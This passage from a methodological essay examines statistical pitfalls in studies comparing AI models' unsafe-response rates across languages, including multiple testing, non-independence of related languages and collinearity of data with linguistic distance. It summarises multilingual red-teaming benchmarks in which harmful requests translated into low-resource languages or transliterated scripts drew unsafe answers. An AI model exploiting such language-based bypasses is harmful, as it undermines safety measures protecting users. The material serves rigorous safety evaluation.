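Leaving out a group can also strengthen a result. In one study of 519 students in 23 schools, the relationship between classroom structure and mathematics scores was not significant (*t* = −1.58), but it became significant without one unusual school (*t* = −2.72). Such a change shows how much a conclusion depends on a single group, but not that anything is wrong with the group. It makes sense to report the slope both with and without English. If the relationship disappears without English, the study has found a difference between English and the other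 languages, not an effect of resource level.

### Too many explanations for ten points

Resource level is rarely the only candidate explanation, so a researcher might add script, word order, distance from English and number of speakers to the regression. Each addition improves the fit, even if it has nothing to do with safety. With *n* languages and *k* irrelevant predictors, the regression will on average appear to explain a share *k*/(*n* − 1) of the variance. Across ten languages, five irrelevant predictors would appear to explain an average of 56% of the variance, and nine would fit all ten points perfectly. This is called *overfitting*. The regression fits chance features of these ten languages and would predict an eleventh badly.

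Searching a database for the best single predictor has the same effect. Most of Grambank's 195 features are yes-or-no questions. If each answer were an independent coin toss, a feature would have a 1 in 32 chance of perfectly separating three safe languages from three unsafe ones, so about six of the 195 would do it by luck. Real answers are not independent coin tosses, but a researcher who looks through the list after seeing the results is still likely to find a feature that fits.

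Comparing languages in pairs also produces false positives. Ten languages form 45 pairs, so if a model were equally safe in all of them, tests at the 5% threshold would give an average of 2.25 false positives. With 60 languages, there would be 1,770 pairs and about 88 false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, but with few languages the new threshold can be impossible to meet. A study that compares five high-resource with five low-resource languages on eight models would need *p* < 0.00625 for each model. The exact test can't give a *p*-value below 0.008, so no model could show a significant difference, however wide the gap. A better method reshuffles the tier labels for all the models together, which accounts for the similarities between them. *Permutation‐based multiple testing corrections for P‐values and confidence intervals* notes that such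 methods stay exact with any number of groups, while ordinary standard errors are probably biased with seven groups per arm.

Even a single comparison can hide several tests if researchers can choose the tiers after seeing the results. Take Olmo's rates again, with French, Chinese and German as high-resource and Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu as low-resource. Hindi, at 18.5%, is the only language whose place is uncertain, and published papers have put it in all three tiers. A Mann–Whitney test gives these results:

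| Tier of Hindi | Languages compared | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| High | 4 high, 4 low | 0.20 |
| Medium, left out | 3 high, 4 low | 0.057 |
| Low | 3 high, 5 low | 0.036 |

Newer measures of resource level give researchers more options. *ABAQUS* (2026) scores 8,168 languages on six dimensions and combines the scores into one index, so a researcher could try seven predictors. The paper recommends using the dimension that suits the task instead of the index, because languages with very different resources can get similar totals. This is good advice if researchers choose the dimension before seeing their results. Otherwise, they should report the results for every measure and cut-off they tried.

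### A small study with a small p-value

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, used a laptop to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model, in English and five other languages. The study started with 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Gaikwad left out 25 about copyright because they turned out to measure ability rather than safety. The model could reproduce song lyrics in English but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The remaining requests were 50 standard ones and 25 that came with a passage of context. One program translated the requests, and another labelled the answers.

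None of the 75 English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) in the other languages. The true rate for English may still be above zero. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula when rates are near zero.

| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |
| Tagalog | 5 | 6.7% | 2.9% to 14.7% |
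| Hindi | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Yoruba | 7 | 9.3% | 4.6% to 18.0% |
| Swahili | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |
| Bengali | 8 | 10.7% | 5.5% to 19.7% |

Gaikwad's main test is Fisher's exact test, which compares 0 in 75 with 35 in 375 and gives *p* = 0.0013. It treats all 450 answers as independent, although the same 75 requests appear in every language. A paired test avoids this problem. Eight requests drew unsafe answers in Swahili but not in English, and none drew unsafe answers only in English, which gives *p* = 0.008. Because Swahili is one of the two worst results among five languages, this value should be multiplied by five, which gives 0.04. This is reasonable evidence that the model gave more answers labelled unsafe in at least one of these languages than in English. For Tagalog alone, the paired test gives 0.06.

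The study provides much less evidence about languages in general. If each language counts as one observation, the result is that English had the lowest rate of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six. The other five don't suggest a pattern by resource level either, since Hindi and Yoruba have the same rate despite very different amounts of text.

The individual figures are even less reliable. The unsafe-response rate in Yoruba on the requests with context was 24%, or six answers out of 25, with a confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. No Yoruba speaker checked the six labels, and if two of those answers were in fact safe, the rate would fall to 16%. The 24% is also tied for the highest of ten such figures (five languages and two kinds of request), and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Gaikwad says that readers should not rely on any single percentage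 and calls the experiment an existence proof, which is a fair description.

### When a few languages are enough

A common objection is that a large effect does not need a large sample, which is true for some claims. For example, one language is enough to disprove the claim that a model's safety training works equally well in every language, as long as the prompts and labels in that language are sound.

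A few languages can also support a broader claim if the gap between tiers is large compared with the differences within each tier. With five languages per tier, a *t*-test reaches significance when the observed gap is at least 1.5 times the standard deviation within tiers, and it has about 80% power when the true gap is twice that standard deviation. Aziz and colleagues found a gap of 44 points in refusal rates between high-resource and low-resource languages. This test could detect a true gap of that size even if rates within each tier had a standard deviation of 20 points, but it could not detect a gap of 10 points with the same spread.

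The objection fails when "large" means large compared with the sampling error from prompts. With thousands of prompts per language, a 3-point gap can be many standard errors wide and still be smaller than the typical difference between two languages in the same tier.

These calculations also assume that the languages are drawn independently from their tiers, and related languages provide less information than independent draws would. Even when a gap is large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, the amount of text may not be the cause, because the tiers may also differ in script, region or translation quality.

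## Why languages are not independent: ancestry, contact, script and shared training data

Counting languages instead of prompts removes one source of false precision, but it still treats ten languages as ten separate tests of a hypothesis. Spanish and Portuguese are so alike that testing the second may add little to what the first showed. Results are *non-independent* when one language's result helps predict another's, beyond what the predictors explain. Anthropologists noticed this problem in the 1880s, and biologists and linguists later found it in their own data.

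### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs among about 350 peoples to the Royal Anthropological Institute in London. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), he counted how often two customs occurred together and compared the count with the number expected by chance. For example, 22 peoples both named parents after their children and had husbands live with the wife's family, when chance would have produced about 11. Tylor took such associations as evidence of causes that act on all of humanity.

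The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, objected that some of these peoples might have borrowed their customs from neighbours or inherited them from common ancestors. He described such customs as "duplicate copies" of one original (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018, *Parasites and politics*). If the 22 peoples descended from five groups that already had both customs, Tylor had evidence of the combination arising five times at most. *Galton's problem* is that societies or languages with a shared history are not separate tests of a hypothesis.

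The anthropologist Raoul Naroll named Galton's problem and proposed early statistical solutions to it. In *Two Solutions to Galton's Problem*, Naroll (1961) tried to separate "functional" associations, in which one trait helps produce another, from "historical" ones, in which the traits merely spread together. He tested two methods on the association between social classes and complex government, using societies along two overland routes. The first method discarded societies that repeated the type of a nearby society. The second compared how tightly the societies that fitted the hypothesis clustered along the routes with how tightly the exceptions did. The societies that fitted clustered more, which suggests that the combination of traits had partly spread between neighbours.

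Biologists have the same problem with species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, imagined 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. Even if two traits evolve randomly and independently, a regression across the 40 species can show a significant relationship because the two groups differ in both traits. Felsenstein calculated that such data contain "more nearly 3 than 40 independent points". Tests based on ranks were almost as vulnerable. Random sampling did not help either, because if two species each give rise to 100 nearly identical ones, a random sample of 50 from the 200 still contains only two kinds of animal.

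Linguists face this problem when they test claims such as that languages with the object before the verb tend to put words like "in" and "from" after the noun. Dryer (1989), in *Large Linguistic Areas and Language Sampling*, counted groups of related languages instead of individual languages. Each group, called a genus, is about as closely related as the Germanic or the Romance languages. Contact can make even unrelated languages alike across a whole continent, so Dryer also checked whether a pattern held within each of several continent-sized areas.

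### Ten languages in two families

An invented safety test of ten languages, five from each of two families, shows how the problem arises. The second column gives the base-10 logarithm of each language's percentage share of Common Crawl, so 0 means 1% and −2 means 0.01%.

| Family | Logarithm of crawl share | Unsafe-response rate, same order | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 5%, 8%, 4%, 8%, 5% | 6% |
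| B | −2.4, −2.2, −2.0, −1.8, −1.6 | 17%, 14%, 18%, 14%, 17% | 16% |

Across the ten languages, the correlation between the two variables is −0.91 (*p* ≈ 0.0002), and each tenfold increase in crawl share goes with a fall of 4.6 percentage points in the unsafe-response rate. But within each family, the correlation is exactly zero. The overall correlation reflects only the difference between the families: family B has less text and a higher average unsafe-response rate than family A. Any other difference between them, such as their scripts or the quality of the translations, would explain that difference in rates equally well.

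The p-value also underestimates how often chance alone would produce such a correlation. With the same scatter within families, any gap of 3 points or more between the two family averages would make the correlation significant at 0.05. Suppose family averages vary with a standard deviation of 5 points for reasons unrelated to the amount of text. Two families would then differ by at least 3 points about 67% of the time, so the test would have a false positive rate of about 67% instead of 5%. Adding five similar languages from each family would lower the p-value to below one in a million, but the comparison would still be between two families.

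### How often the ordinary test goes wrong

Real samples usually contain more than two families, and their members are less uniform. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) measured how much non-independence distorts results in a more realistic setting. They simulated data for 236 nations, with two variables that had no effect on each other. Nations had more similar values on each variable if they were either geographically closer or had more closely related languages, depending on the simulation. This similarity accounted for 20%, 50% or 80% of the variation.

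An ordinary regression should have found a false relationship in 5% of the simulated datasets. It found one in as many as 77% when both variables clustered strongly on the map, and in 36% when both clustered strongly by linguistic ancestry. Adding a separate term for each language family reduced the 36% only to 32%, since members of a family still resemble one another to different degrees. Even that reduction may be due to chance, because with 100 datasets per setting, each of these two figures has a standard error of almost 5 points. A model that let nations resemble one another in proportion to the closeness of their languages eliminated the false positives that came from ancestry.

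Claessens and colleagues then reanalysed 12 published correlations across nations, on subjects such as economic growth and cultural values. After they allowed for proximity or shared ancestry, six of the 12 had intervals that included zero. Those six relationships may still be real, because the reanalysis mostly used the simplest version of each result and greater uncertainty is not evidence of no effect.

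These percentages can't be carried over directly to a test of 20 or 60 languages. A formula for equal-sized families gives a rough idea of what to expect:

Inflation of the slope's variance ≈ 1 + (*m* − 1)ρₓρₑ

Here *m* is the number of languages per family, ρₓ is the correlation in resource level between members of a family, and ρₑ is the same correlation for the *residuals*, the differences between the observed rates and the regression line. It is the design effect again, with families of languages in place of languages full of prompts. If either correlation is zero, the variance isn't inflated at all. For 60 languages with no real relationship between resource level and safety, the formula implies these approximate false positive rates at the 5% threshold:

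| ρₓ and ρₑ | 30 families of 2 | 12 families of 5 | 6 families of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 17% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 30% | 45% |

Every column has the same number of languages. A sample of 60 languages from 6 families can therefore be much more misleading than a sample of 60 from 30 families, even though both studies would report *n* = 60.

### Does the problem apply to AI models?

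The ordinary test assumes that related languages have no similarity in their safety results beyond what resource level and any other predictors in the regression explain. If some similarity remains, and resource level also clusters by family, the test will usually produce p-values that are too small. The test's assumption is a matter of mathematics, but evidence is needed to show that related languages tend to get similar safety results from AI models and that the predictors don't fully explain this similarity.

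Some indirect evidence comes from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. It covers 32 languages and two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. One method averages a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) over 10 million tokens, or pieces of text, in each language. The difference between two languages' averages gives a direction, and adding that direction to the model's activity pushes its answers from one language towards the other. The directions for Spanish, French, Portuguese, Italian and Romanian were very similar to one another. The Germanic and Slavic languages also formed separate clusters.

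The Slavic cluster is the most informative because it includes Russian and Ukrainian, which use Cyrillic, and Polish, Czech and Slovak, which use the Latin alphabet, so a shared script can't fully explain it. But *CLaS-Bench* did not measure refusals. Two languages can have similar representations inside a model and still have very different unsafe-response rates, for instance if the model received safety training in only one of them.

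A benchmark called *Minionese* is closer to the question. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested three small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages, which they sorted into four tiers by availability of training data. The languages belong to nine families:

| Tier | Languages | Families |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most data) | English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese | Indo-European (4), Sino-Tibetan |
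| 2 | Russian, Arabic, Korean, Japanese | Indo-European, Afro-Asiatic, Koreanic, Japonic |
| 3 | Hindi, Turkish, Indonesian, Swahili | Indo-European, Turkic, Austronesian, Atlantic-Congo |
| 4 (least data) | Scottish Gaelic, Javanese, Yoruba, Zulu, Guaraní | Indo-European, Austronesian, Atlantic-Congo (2), Tupian |

The study counted an attack as successful whenever its AI judge did not label the answer a refusal. Off-topic answers therefore counted as successes, so the reported rates may be higher than the true rates of unsafe responses. With ordinary translations, Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4.

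Tier left a lot unexplained. Swahili, in Tier 3, had rates of 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, far above those models' Tier 4 averages of about 55% and 35%. Swahili is related to Zulu and, more distantly, to Yoruba, for which Llama's rates were 97% and 100%. Unusually high rates in related languages are expected under the second premise. However, Scottish Gaelic, from a different family, reached 98% on Llama and 90% on Qwen, so these few languages can't show that family matters.

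The same table also contains some evidence for the resource explanation. Llama's rate was 15% in Hindi and 98% in Scottish Gaelic, which has less data. Both languages are Indo-European, so a difference in family can't explain the gap, although they belong to different branches and differ in many other ways.

### Safety training has no ancestor language

A defender of the ordinary test can object that languages don't inherit safety behaviour. Swahili and Zulu descend from a common ancestor, but developers decide how a model handles harmful requests, and they could add safety training in Swahili without adding any in Zulu. Felsenstein allowed for a similar exception in biology. If a trait responds almost instantly to the current environment, a species' ancestry leaves no trace in it and the problem doesn't arise.

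The objection is right about the cause, but correlated residuals invalidate the regression's standard errors whatever the cause. A model that learned much of its Zulu and Swahili from similar material might fail on the same requests in both, without any inheritance of safety behaviour. Bromham and colleagues answer a similar objection about human cultures, which can also change quickly. They argue that this capacity for rapid change is a reason to test whether related cultures still resemble one another, rather than assume that they don't.

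Ignoring family relationships also requires an assumption. In Bromham and colleagues' example, an analysis without any correction assumes that the Netherlands is no more likely to resemble Belgium than to resemble Zimbabwe. A safety comparison without correction likewise assumes that, once resource level is known, a model's result in Zulu predicts its result in Xhosa, a very close relative, no better than its result in Korean.

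The objection does weaken the case for assuming that languages in the same family will have similar results. In Neuwinger and colleagues' results for Olmo, French has the lowest rate on translated prompts and Albanian the highest, though both are Indo-European. This doesn't rule out correlated residuals, since French has far more text than Albanian and the two are only distantly related. But it shows that membership of a large family is a poor guide to a language's result. Researchers have to measure how much resemblance remains, and between which languages.

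### Moran's I

*Moran's I* is a standard measure of whether neighbouring cases have similar values. Geographers use it for places on a map, but "neighbours" can equally be languages in the same family or with the same script. Applied to the residuals of a regression, it is:

*I* = (*n*/*W*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ / Σᵢ *e*ᵢ²

Here *n* is the number of languages and *e*ᵢ is the residual of language *i*. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ measures how closely languages *i* and *j* are connected, for example 1 if they belong to the same family and 0 if they don't. Each *w*ᵢᵢ is 0, and *W* is the sum of all the weights. When connected languages tend to lie on the same side of the regression line, the products *e*ᵢ*e*ⱼ are mostly positive and so is *I*. If the residuals have no pattern, *I* averages about −1/(*n* − 1), slightly below zero.

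Suppose a study covers ten languages in five related pairs, with these residuals in percentage points: 4 and 3, −3 and −4, 3 and 2, −1 and −2, −1 and −1. The products within pairs are 12, 12, 6, 2 and 1, which sum to 33. The formula counts each pair twice, so the double sum is 66. The squared residuals sum to 70, and *n* and *W* are both 10, so *I* = 66/70 = 0.94.

A researcher can test whether chance could produce such a value by shuffling the residuals among the languages and recalculating *I* each time. Ten languages can be split into five pairs in 945 ways, and only 6 of them give a value as high as 0.94, so *p* ≈ 0.006. Shuffling is only approximately valid for residuals, because fitting the line makes them slightly dependent on one another, but a result this extreme would be a clear warning that the languages are not independent.

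Moran's *I* can miss dependence within language families when a study includes few families. In the earlier example with two families of five languages, the unsafe-response rates have an *I* of 0.87, but the residuals from the regression on crawl share have an *I* of −0.21, which shows no clustering by family. The regression attributed almost all of the difference between the families to resource level, which removed it from the residuals. The check can detect a family effect only if the study includes several families at similar resource levels. With ten languages it also has little power, so a nonsignificant *I* is weak evidence of independence.

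In *A method for testing the assumption of phylogenetic independence in comparative data*, Abouheif (1999) recommends that biologists test for independence both before and after applying a correction. The second test matters because a correction based on the wrong relationships may not remove the resemblance. A safety researcher could calculate *I* with weights for family, then for geographical distance and for script, and report all three results. Choosing only the most convenient set of weights would repeat the problem of trying several tiers for Hindi.

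A high *I* shows that the ordinary standard errors are unreliable, but it doesn't show how to correct them. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns against controlling for non-independence by default. In its simulations, doing so could remove bias, improve precision, do nothing, reduce precision or introduce new bias, depending on what caused the resemblance. Researchers therefore need to consider the possible causes before choosing a correction.

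### How results in different languages become linked

Related languages share words inherited from a common ancestor. "Poison", for example, is *veneno* in both Spanish and Portuguese. A model that has learned from Spanish text that requests about poison are dangerous can apply some of that learning to Portuguese, where many of the surrounding words are also similar. Transfer can also run from Portuguese to Spanish, so a weakness in either language may appear in the other. The effect should be stronger between languages that separated more recently. Spanish and Portuguese share much more recognisable vocabulary than Spanish and Hindi do, although all three are Indo-European.

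**Borrowing and regional convergence.** Contact links languages that have no known common ancestor. Swahili took many words from Arabic, and Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese took thousands from Chinese. Opportunities for contact are common, since half of the world's languages have a neighbour within 30 kilometres, according to Bickel (2015) in *Large and ancient linguistic areas*. But it is hard to say where one contact area ends and another begins. Thomason writes in *Linguistic areas and language history* that linguists still have little consensus on the general nature of such areas after more than a century of research. Any set of weights for contact therefore involves judgement.

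Recent borrowing may matter more for safety tests than ancient borrowing. Many languages use English words for computing, so requests about hacking may contain English terms in dozens of languages, whereas requests about theft or violence do not. The links between languages could then differ by category of harm, and an average over all categories would hide this.

Customs and technologies spread along the same routes as words, which produces accidental correlations. Roberts and Winters (2013) point out in *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* that two unrelated traits are much more likely to be correlated if both spread geographically than if they change at random. Web access also spreads this way, so neighbouring languages can have similar shares of web-crawl data for reasons unrelated to their grammar.

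**Script and tokens.** Before a language model processes text, a program divides it into tokens, which are frequent words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. Two languages with the same alphabet can share many tokens, including some with unrelated meanings, while the same word in two scripts may have no token in common. Text in scripts that are rare in the training data also tends to be split into more and smaller tokens. A model could therefore have the same difficulty with Amharic and Tigrinya because both use the Ethiopic script, which their shared ancestry doesn't directly explain.

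*Minionese* has a condition that changes the script of a request but not its language, and the results did not follow the resource tiers. The rates were between 84% and 99% for Korean, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi on the models reported, and 0% for French. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the outcome in this condition depends more on a language's usual script than on its resource level. Some results don't fit that conclusion well. Russian doesn't use the Latin alphabet, yet its rate on Qwen was 48 points below the English baseline. Yoruba is already written in the script the condition converts to, so its text should hardly have changed, but Qwen's rate fell from 75% with ordinary translation to 0%. This suggests that something in the procedure other than script affected the answers. The results are still a reason to record script separately from tier, but they can't be used to estimate reliably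 how much script matters.

In many languages with little digital text, much of that text consists of Bible translations, Wikipedia articles and machine-translated pages. A model may therefore learn religious vocabulary in all of these languages and very little about fraud or drugs in any of them. Institutions also produce similar text in different languages. Irish and Maltese are unrelated and spoken far apart, but the European Union publishes laws and official documents in both.

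Measuring crawl share from web archives can also produce errors that are correlated across languages. If a language-identification program labels pages in one language as a closely related language, it will undercount the first and overcount the second. If a developer writes safety examples in certain major languages, those languages share an advantage that crawl share measures only roughly.

Translating the prompts could make results similar across languages even if the model treated every language independently. Many studies translate all their prompts with one system. Ifebi and colleagues, for example, used Google Translate for all 18 languages. A system that has learned related languages together may make the same error in each, such as turning a harmful request into a vague one. The unsafe-response rate then falls in those languages because of the translation rather than the model.

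*Minionese* also translated non-English answers back into English before its AI judge labelled them, so errors at this stage could be common to several languages too. By contrast, native speakers corrected the machine translations in *CLaS-Bench*. Good human translation can reduce this source of dependence, but it can't change the vocabulary, scripts or web sources that affect the model itself.

### Languages that separate the explanations

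These links usually occur together. Spanish and Portuguese have a recent common ancestor, a border, an alphabet and many similar websites, so a similar result in both says little about the reason. Some other pairs of languages are more useful:

| Pair | Closely related? | Long contact? | Same main script? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Urdu | yes | yes | no |
| Polish and Ukrainian | yes | yes | no |
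| Maltese and Arabic | yes | yes, mostly in the past | no |
| Maltese and Italian | no | yes | yes |
| Hungarian and Slovak | no | yes | yes |
| Malay and Malagasy | fairly | little in recent centuries | yes |

Hindi and Urdu differ mainly in script, with Hindi written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. If a model's residuals were similar in Hindi and Urdu, script would be an unlikely explanation for the similarity. If Urdu's residual were closer to those of Persian and Arabic, script would be a more likely explanation, but vocabulary could also contribute, because formal Urdu uses many Persian and Arabic words where formal Hindi uses words from Sanskrit. A researcher could reduce the difference in vocabulary by writing the requests in everyday language and checking them with speakers of both languages.

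Maltese descends from a variety of Arabic, but it has borrowed heavily from Sicilian and Italian and uses the Latin alphabet. A correction based on language family would group its safety results with those for Arabic, while one based on contact or script would group them with those for Italian. The results could also resemble those for other languages with little training text, whatever their history.

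Results from *CLaS-Bench* fit the third possibility best, although they concern control over the output language, not safety. Its score, from 0 to 100, combines how often the model answers in the intended language with how relevant the answers are. When researchers used the average directions to make Llama answer in a chosen language, the score was 94.7 for Italian, 88.8 for Arabic and 15.6 for Maltese. Swahili (49.8), Kazakh (42.1) and Georgian (32.9) also scored low, although they belong to three other families. A plain instruction in English to answer in Maltese scored 68.7, so the low Maltese score was not simply due to an inability to write the language.

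If safety results followed the same pattern, a regression on resource level would already explain much of the resemblance, leaving little in the Maltese residual that results for Arabic or Italian could predict. If they followed ancestry instead, a correction based on the family tree would be appropriate. A single language or pair can't settle this, because languages also differ in ways that the table leaves out. A study of several such pairs could compare sets of weights for family, contact and script on the same residuals, instead of assuming in advance that one set is right.

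## Separating scarce training data from language structure

Languages with more digital text tend to be more like English. If a model gives more unsafe answers in Yoruba than in German, it may have learned from too little Yoruba text, or it may have trouble because Yoruba's structure is less like that of English. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), lists both among the factors that affect how well safety training carries over to other languages. Because the two tend to occur together, most samples of languages provide little information about which matters more.

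### Why text and structure vary together

The languages that dominated the early web came from rich countries with high literacy, long traditions of printing and early access to computers. In many of those countries, most people speak a Germanic or Romance language. Multilingual training collections still favour Indo-European languages, as Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) note in their review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*.

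The same history made English the standard of comparison. If the leading developers had trained their models mainly on Korean, researchers would measure distance from Korean and would count Japanese as a close language because its grammar is similar in many ways.

A *causal diagram* sets out which variables directly affect which others. A simple one for cross-language safety tests contains these links:

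| Cause | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| History and wealth | Amount of text | Schooling, publishing and internet access produce digital text |
| History and wealth | Distance from English | English became the main training language, and many rich societies speak related languages |
| History and wealth | Safety training in the language | Developers give priority to large markets |
| Language structure | Distance from English | Grammar and word formation differ |
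| Amount of text | Unsafe-response rate | With more text, a model may recognise harmful requests better |
| Distance from English | Unsafe-response rate | English safety training may carry over less to distant languages |
| Safety training in the language | Unsafe-response rate | Examples of refusals teach the model to refuse |

The amount of training text in a language can be correlated with safety even if it has no effect on safety. History and wealth increase the amount of text in a language and also make the language more likely to be close to English and to receive its own safety training. To isolate the effect of text, a researcher would have to compare languages that are equally distant from English and have had equal safety training. Distance can be measured, but developers seldom publish how much safety training they did in each language, so researchers can usually control only for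 distance, which leaves part of the confounding in place.

### When no regression can separate them

Consider an extreme case. Every high-resource language in a study has a crawl share of 1% and a distance of 0.2 from English, and every low-resource language has a share of 0.01% and a distance of 0.6. The model's unsafe-response rate is 5% in the high-resource languages and 25% in the low-resource ones. At least three explanations fit these results perfectly:

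| Explanation | Effect of ten times more text | Effect of 0.1 more distance | Predicted rate with little text, close to English | Predicted rate with much text, far from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | −10 points | none | 25% | 5% |
| Distance only | none | +5 points | 5% | 25% |
| Both | −5 points | +2.5 points | 15% | 15% |

No regression can separate the two explanations, because distance in this sample is an exact function of the logarithm of crawl share. Testing more languages of the same two kinds wouldn't help, because the explanations' predictions differ only for kinds of language that are not in the study. The sample lacks *overlap*, meaning that no two of its languages have the same distance but different amounts of text.

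In real samples, the values vary a little within each group, so a regression will return an answer. That answer depends heavily on a few unusual languages and on the assumption that straight lines describe both effects. These languages would provide better evidence:

| | Fairly close to English | Far from English |
|---|---|---|
| Much text | German, Dutch | Japanese, Chinese |
| Little text | Faroese, West Frisian | Yoruba, Khmer |

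Most studies compare languages that resemble English and have plentiful training data with languages that differ from English and have little. Faroese, which resembles English but has little data, and Japanese, which differs from English but has plenty, can help separate the two effects, although neither is a perfect test. A model can apply some of what it learned from Danish to Faroese, so Faroese's share of the web crawl understates how much useful text the model had. Japanese has a large market and may have received more safety training than its distance from English would suggest. Olmo's results don't settle the question, because the model was about as safe in Chinese as in German but much less safe in Japanese.

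A study needs all four combinations because the effect of scarce text may depend on a language's distance from English. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) found that closeness to English consistently improved translations by GPT-4 and Llama 2 when a language had little training data, and that plentiful data could compensate for distance. If safety follows the same pattern, scarce data would reduce it only a little in Faroese but much more in Yoruba, so a single slope for the amount of training data would not describe both languages.

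Even a study designed to separate the effects of training data and grammar can have little evidence for doing so. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Greek and Catalan, using the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text. The languages rank English, Spanish, Greek, Catalan by number of speakers, and English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek from simplest to most complex grammar. The rankings differ only in the order of Greek and Catalan, so most of the evidence for choosing between the two explanations has to come from that pair. The models did better in Greek, as the data explanation predicts, but the difference was not significant when BERT, which failed the task, was excluded (*p* = 0.07).

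*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematics, uses a better-designed sample of 15 languages, chosen so that resource level would not simply follow family or script. Five of them (Icelandic, Danish, Dutch, German and English) are Germanic languages with very different amounts of text. When the effects of text quantity and structural distance from English were estimated together, an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of crawl pages multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, while the same increase in structural distance multiplied them by about 0.78. Both factors seem to matter for school mathematics, and text matters more. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill, so their relative importance may not be the same for safety.

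### What a correlation of 0.89 costs

Correlation between predictors is called *collinearity*. Unless the correlation is perfect, a regression can still separate the effects of two predictors, but less precisely. If their correlation is *r*, the variance of each estimated slope is 1/(1 − *r*²) times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors and the same scatter around the fitted values.

| Correlation between text and distance | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by | Uncorrelated languages worth as much as 60 |
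|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 45 |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 22 |
| 0.89 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 1 |

The errors in the two slopes are also linked. If chance makes the effect of distance look too strong, it usually makes the effect of text look too weak. A study may therefore find that text and distance are jointly significant even though neither slope is significant by itself.

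The value of 0.89 comes from *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which did not study safety. It used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and measured how well the internal activity of seven language models predicted the listeners' brain activity. For models trained mostly on English, the correlation between a language's share of the training text and its structural distance from English was 0.89. The paper prints this value as positive. It should presumably be negative, since more distant languages have smaller shares, but the sign does not affect the loss of precision.

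Guo and colleagues tried to separate the effects of scarce training data and language structure with partial correlations, which measure how two variables are related after removing what a third predicts about each. Prediction quality had a partial correlation of −0.34 with distance after accounting for training share, and −0.47 with training share after accounting for distance. They concluded that both factors contribute and that training share explains more. Taken literally, however, the −0.47 would mean that predictions get worse as training share increases, which contradicts the paper's main finding.

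Three languages are also far too few for this calculation. The small *p*-values depend on the many listeners per language, and Guo and colleagues warn that such values overstate confidence. They estimate that about one degree of freedom remains, meaning one independent piece of information for judging the scatter. Their formula for larger studies, the number of languages minus three, would give zero. They also resampled whole languages to get a more cautious interval, but three languages allow only ten different resamples. Each random resample has a one-in-nine chance of repeating the same language three times, which gives no slope.

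The study's best evidence comes from changing the training data. LLaMA-2-7B learned from text that was about 90% English, and Baichuan2-7B, a model of the same size and basic design, from text that was about 55% Chinese. These are the scores, where 1 is the best that the noise in the brain scans allows:

| Model | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

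Chinese grammar is the same in both rows, so its distance from English can't explain the rise from 0.50 to 0.85. The comparison doesn't show whether distance from a model's main training language matters, because each model did worse in languages that were both rarer in its training text and structurally different from that language.

Collinearity also affects studies with more languages. *Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025), which tested how well models transfer knowledge of word meanings between languages, found that training size predicted success more consistently than grammatical similarity. The two predictors were highly correlated, which the paper takes as further reason to doubt the effect of similarity. But the correlation also makes the effect of training size less certain.

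### The dispute over word structure

Researchers have argued for years about whether some kinds of word structure are harder for language models. In *agglutinative* languages, words are chains of parts that each carry one meaning. The Turkish word *evlerde*, "in the houses", consists of *ev* (house), *ler* (plural) and *de* (in). *Fusional* languages pack several meanings into one ending, like the *-o* in Spanish *hablo*, "I speak", which marks person, number and tense. European languages are often fusional and have plenty of text, while many agglutinative languages have little, so comparing the two types again confounds word structure with the amount of training data.

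In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett and Bergen (2024) began with 1,989 small monolingual models from an earlier study. The models covered 252 languages, and the amounts of training text, from 1 million to 1 billion tokens, were matched across languages. The models for agglutinative languages predicted text worse than those for fusional languages, which seemed to show that structure matters even when the amount of data is equal.

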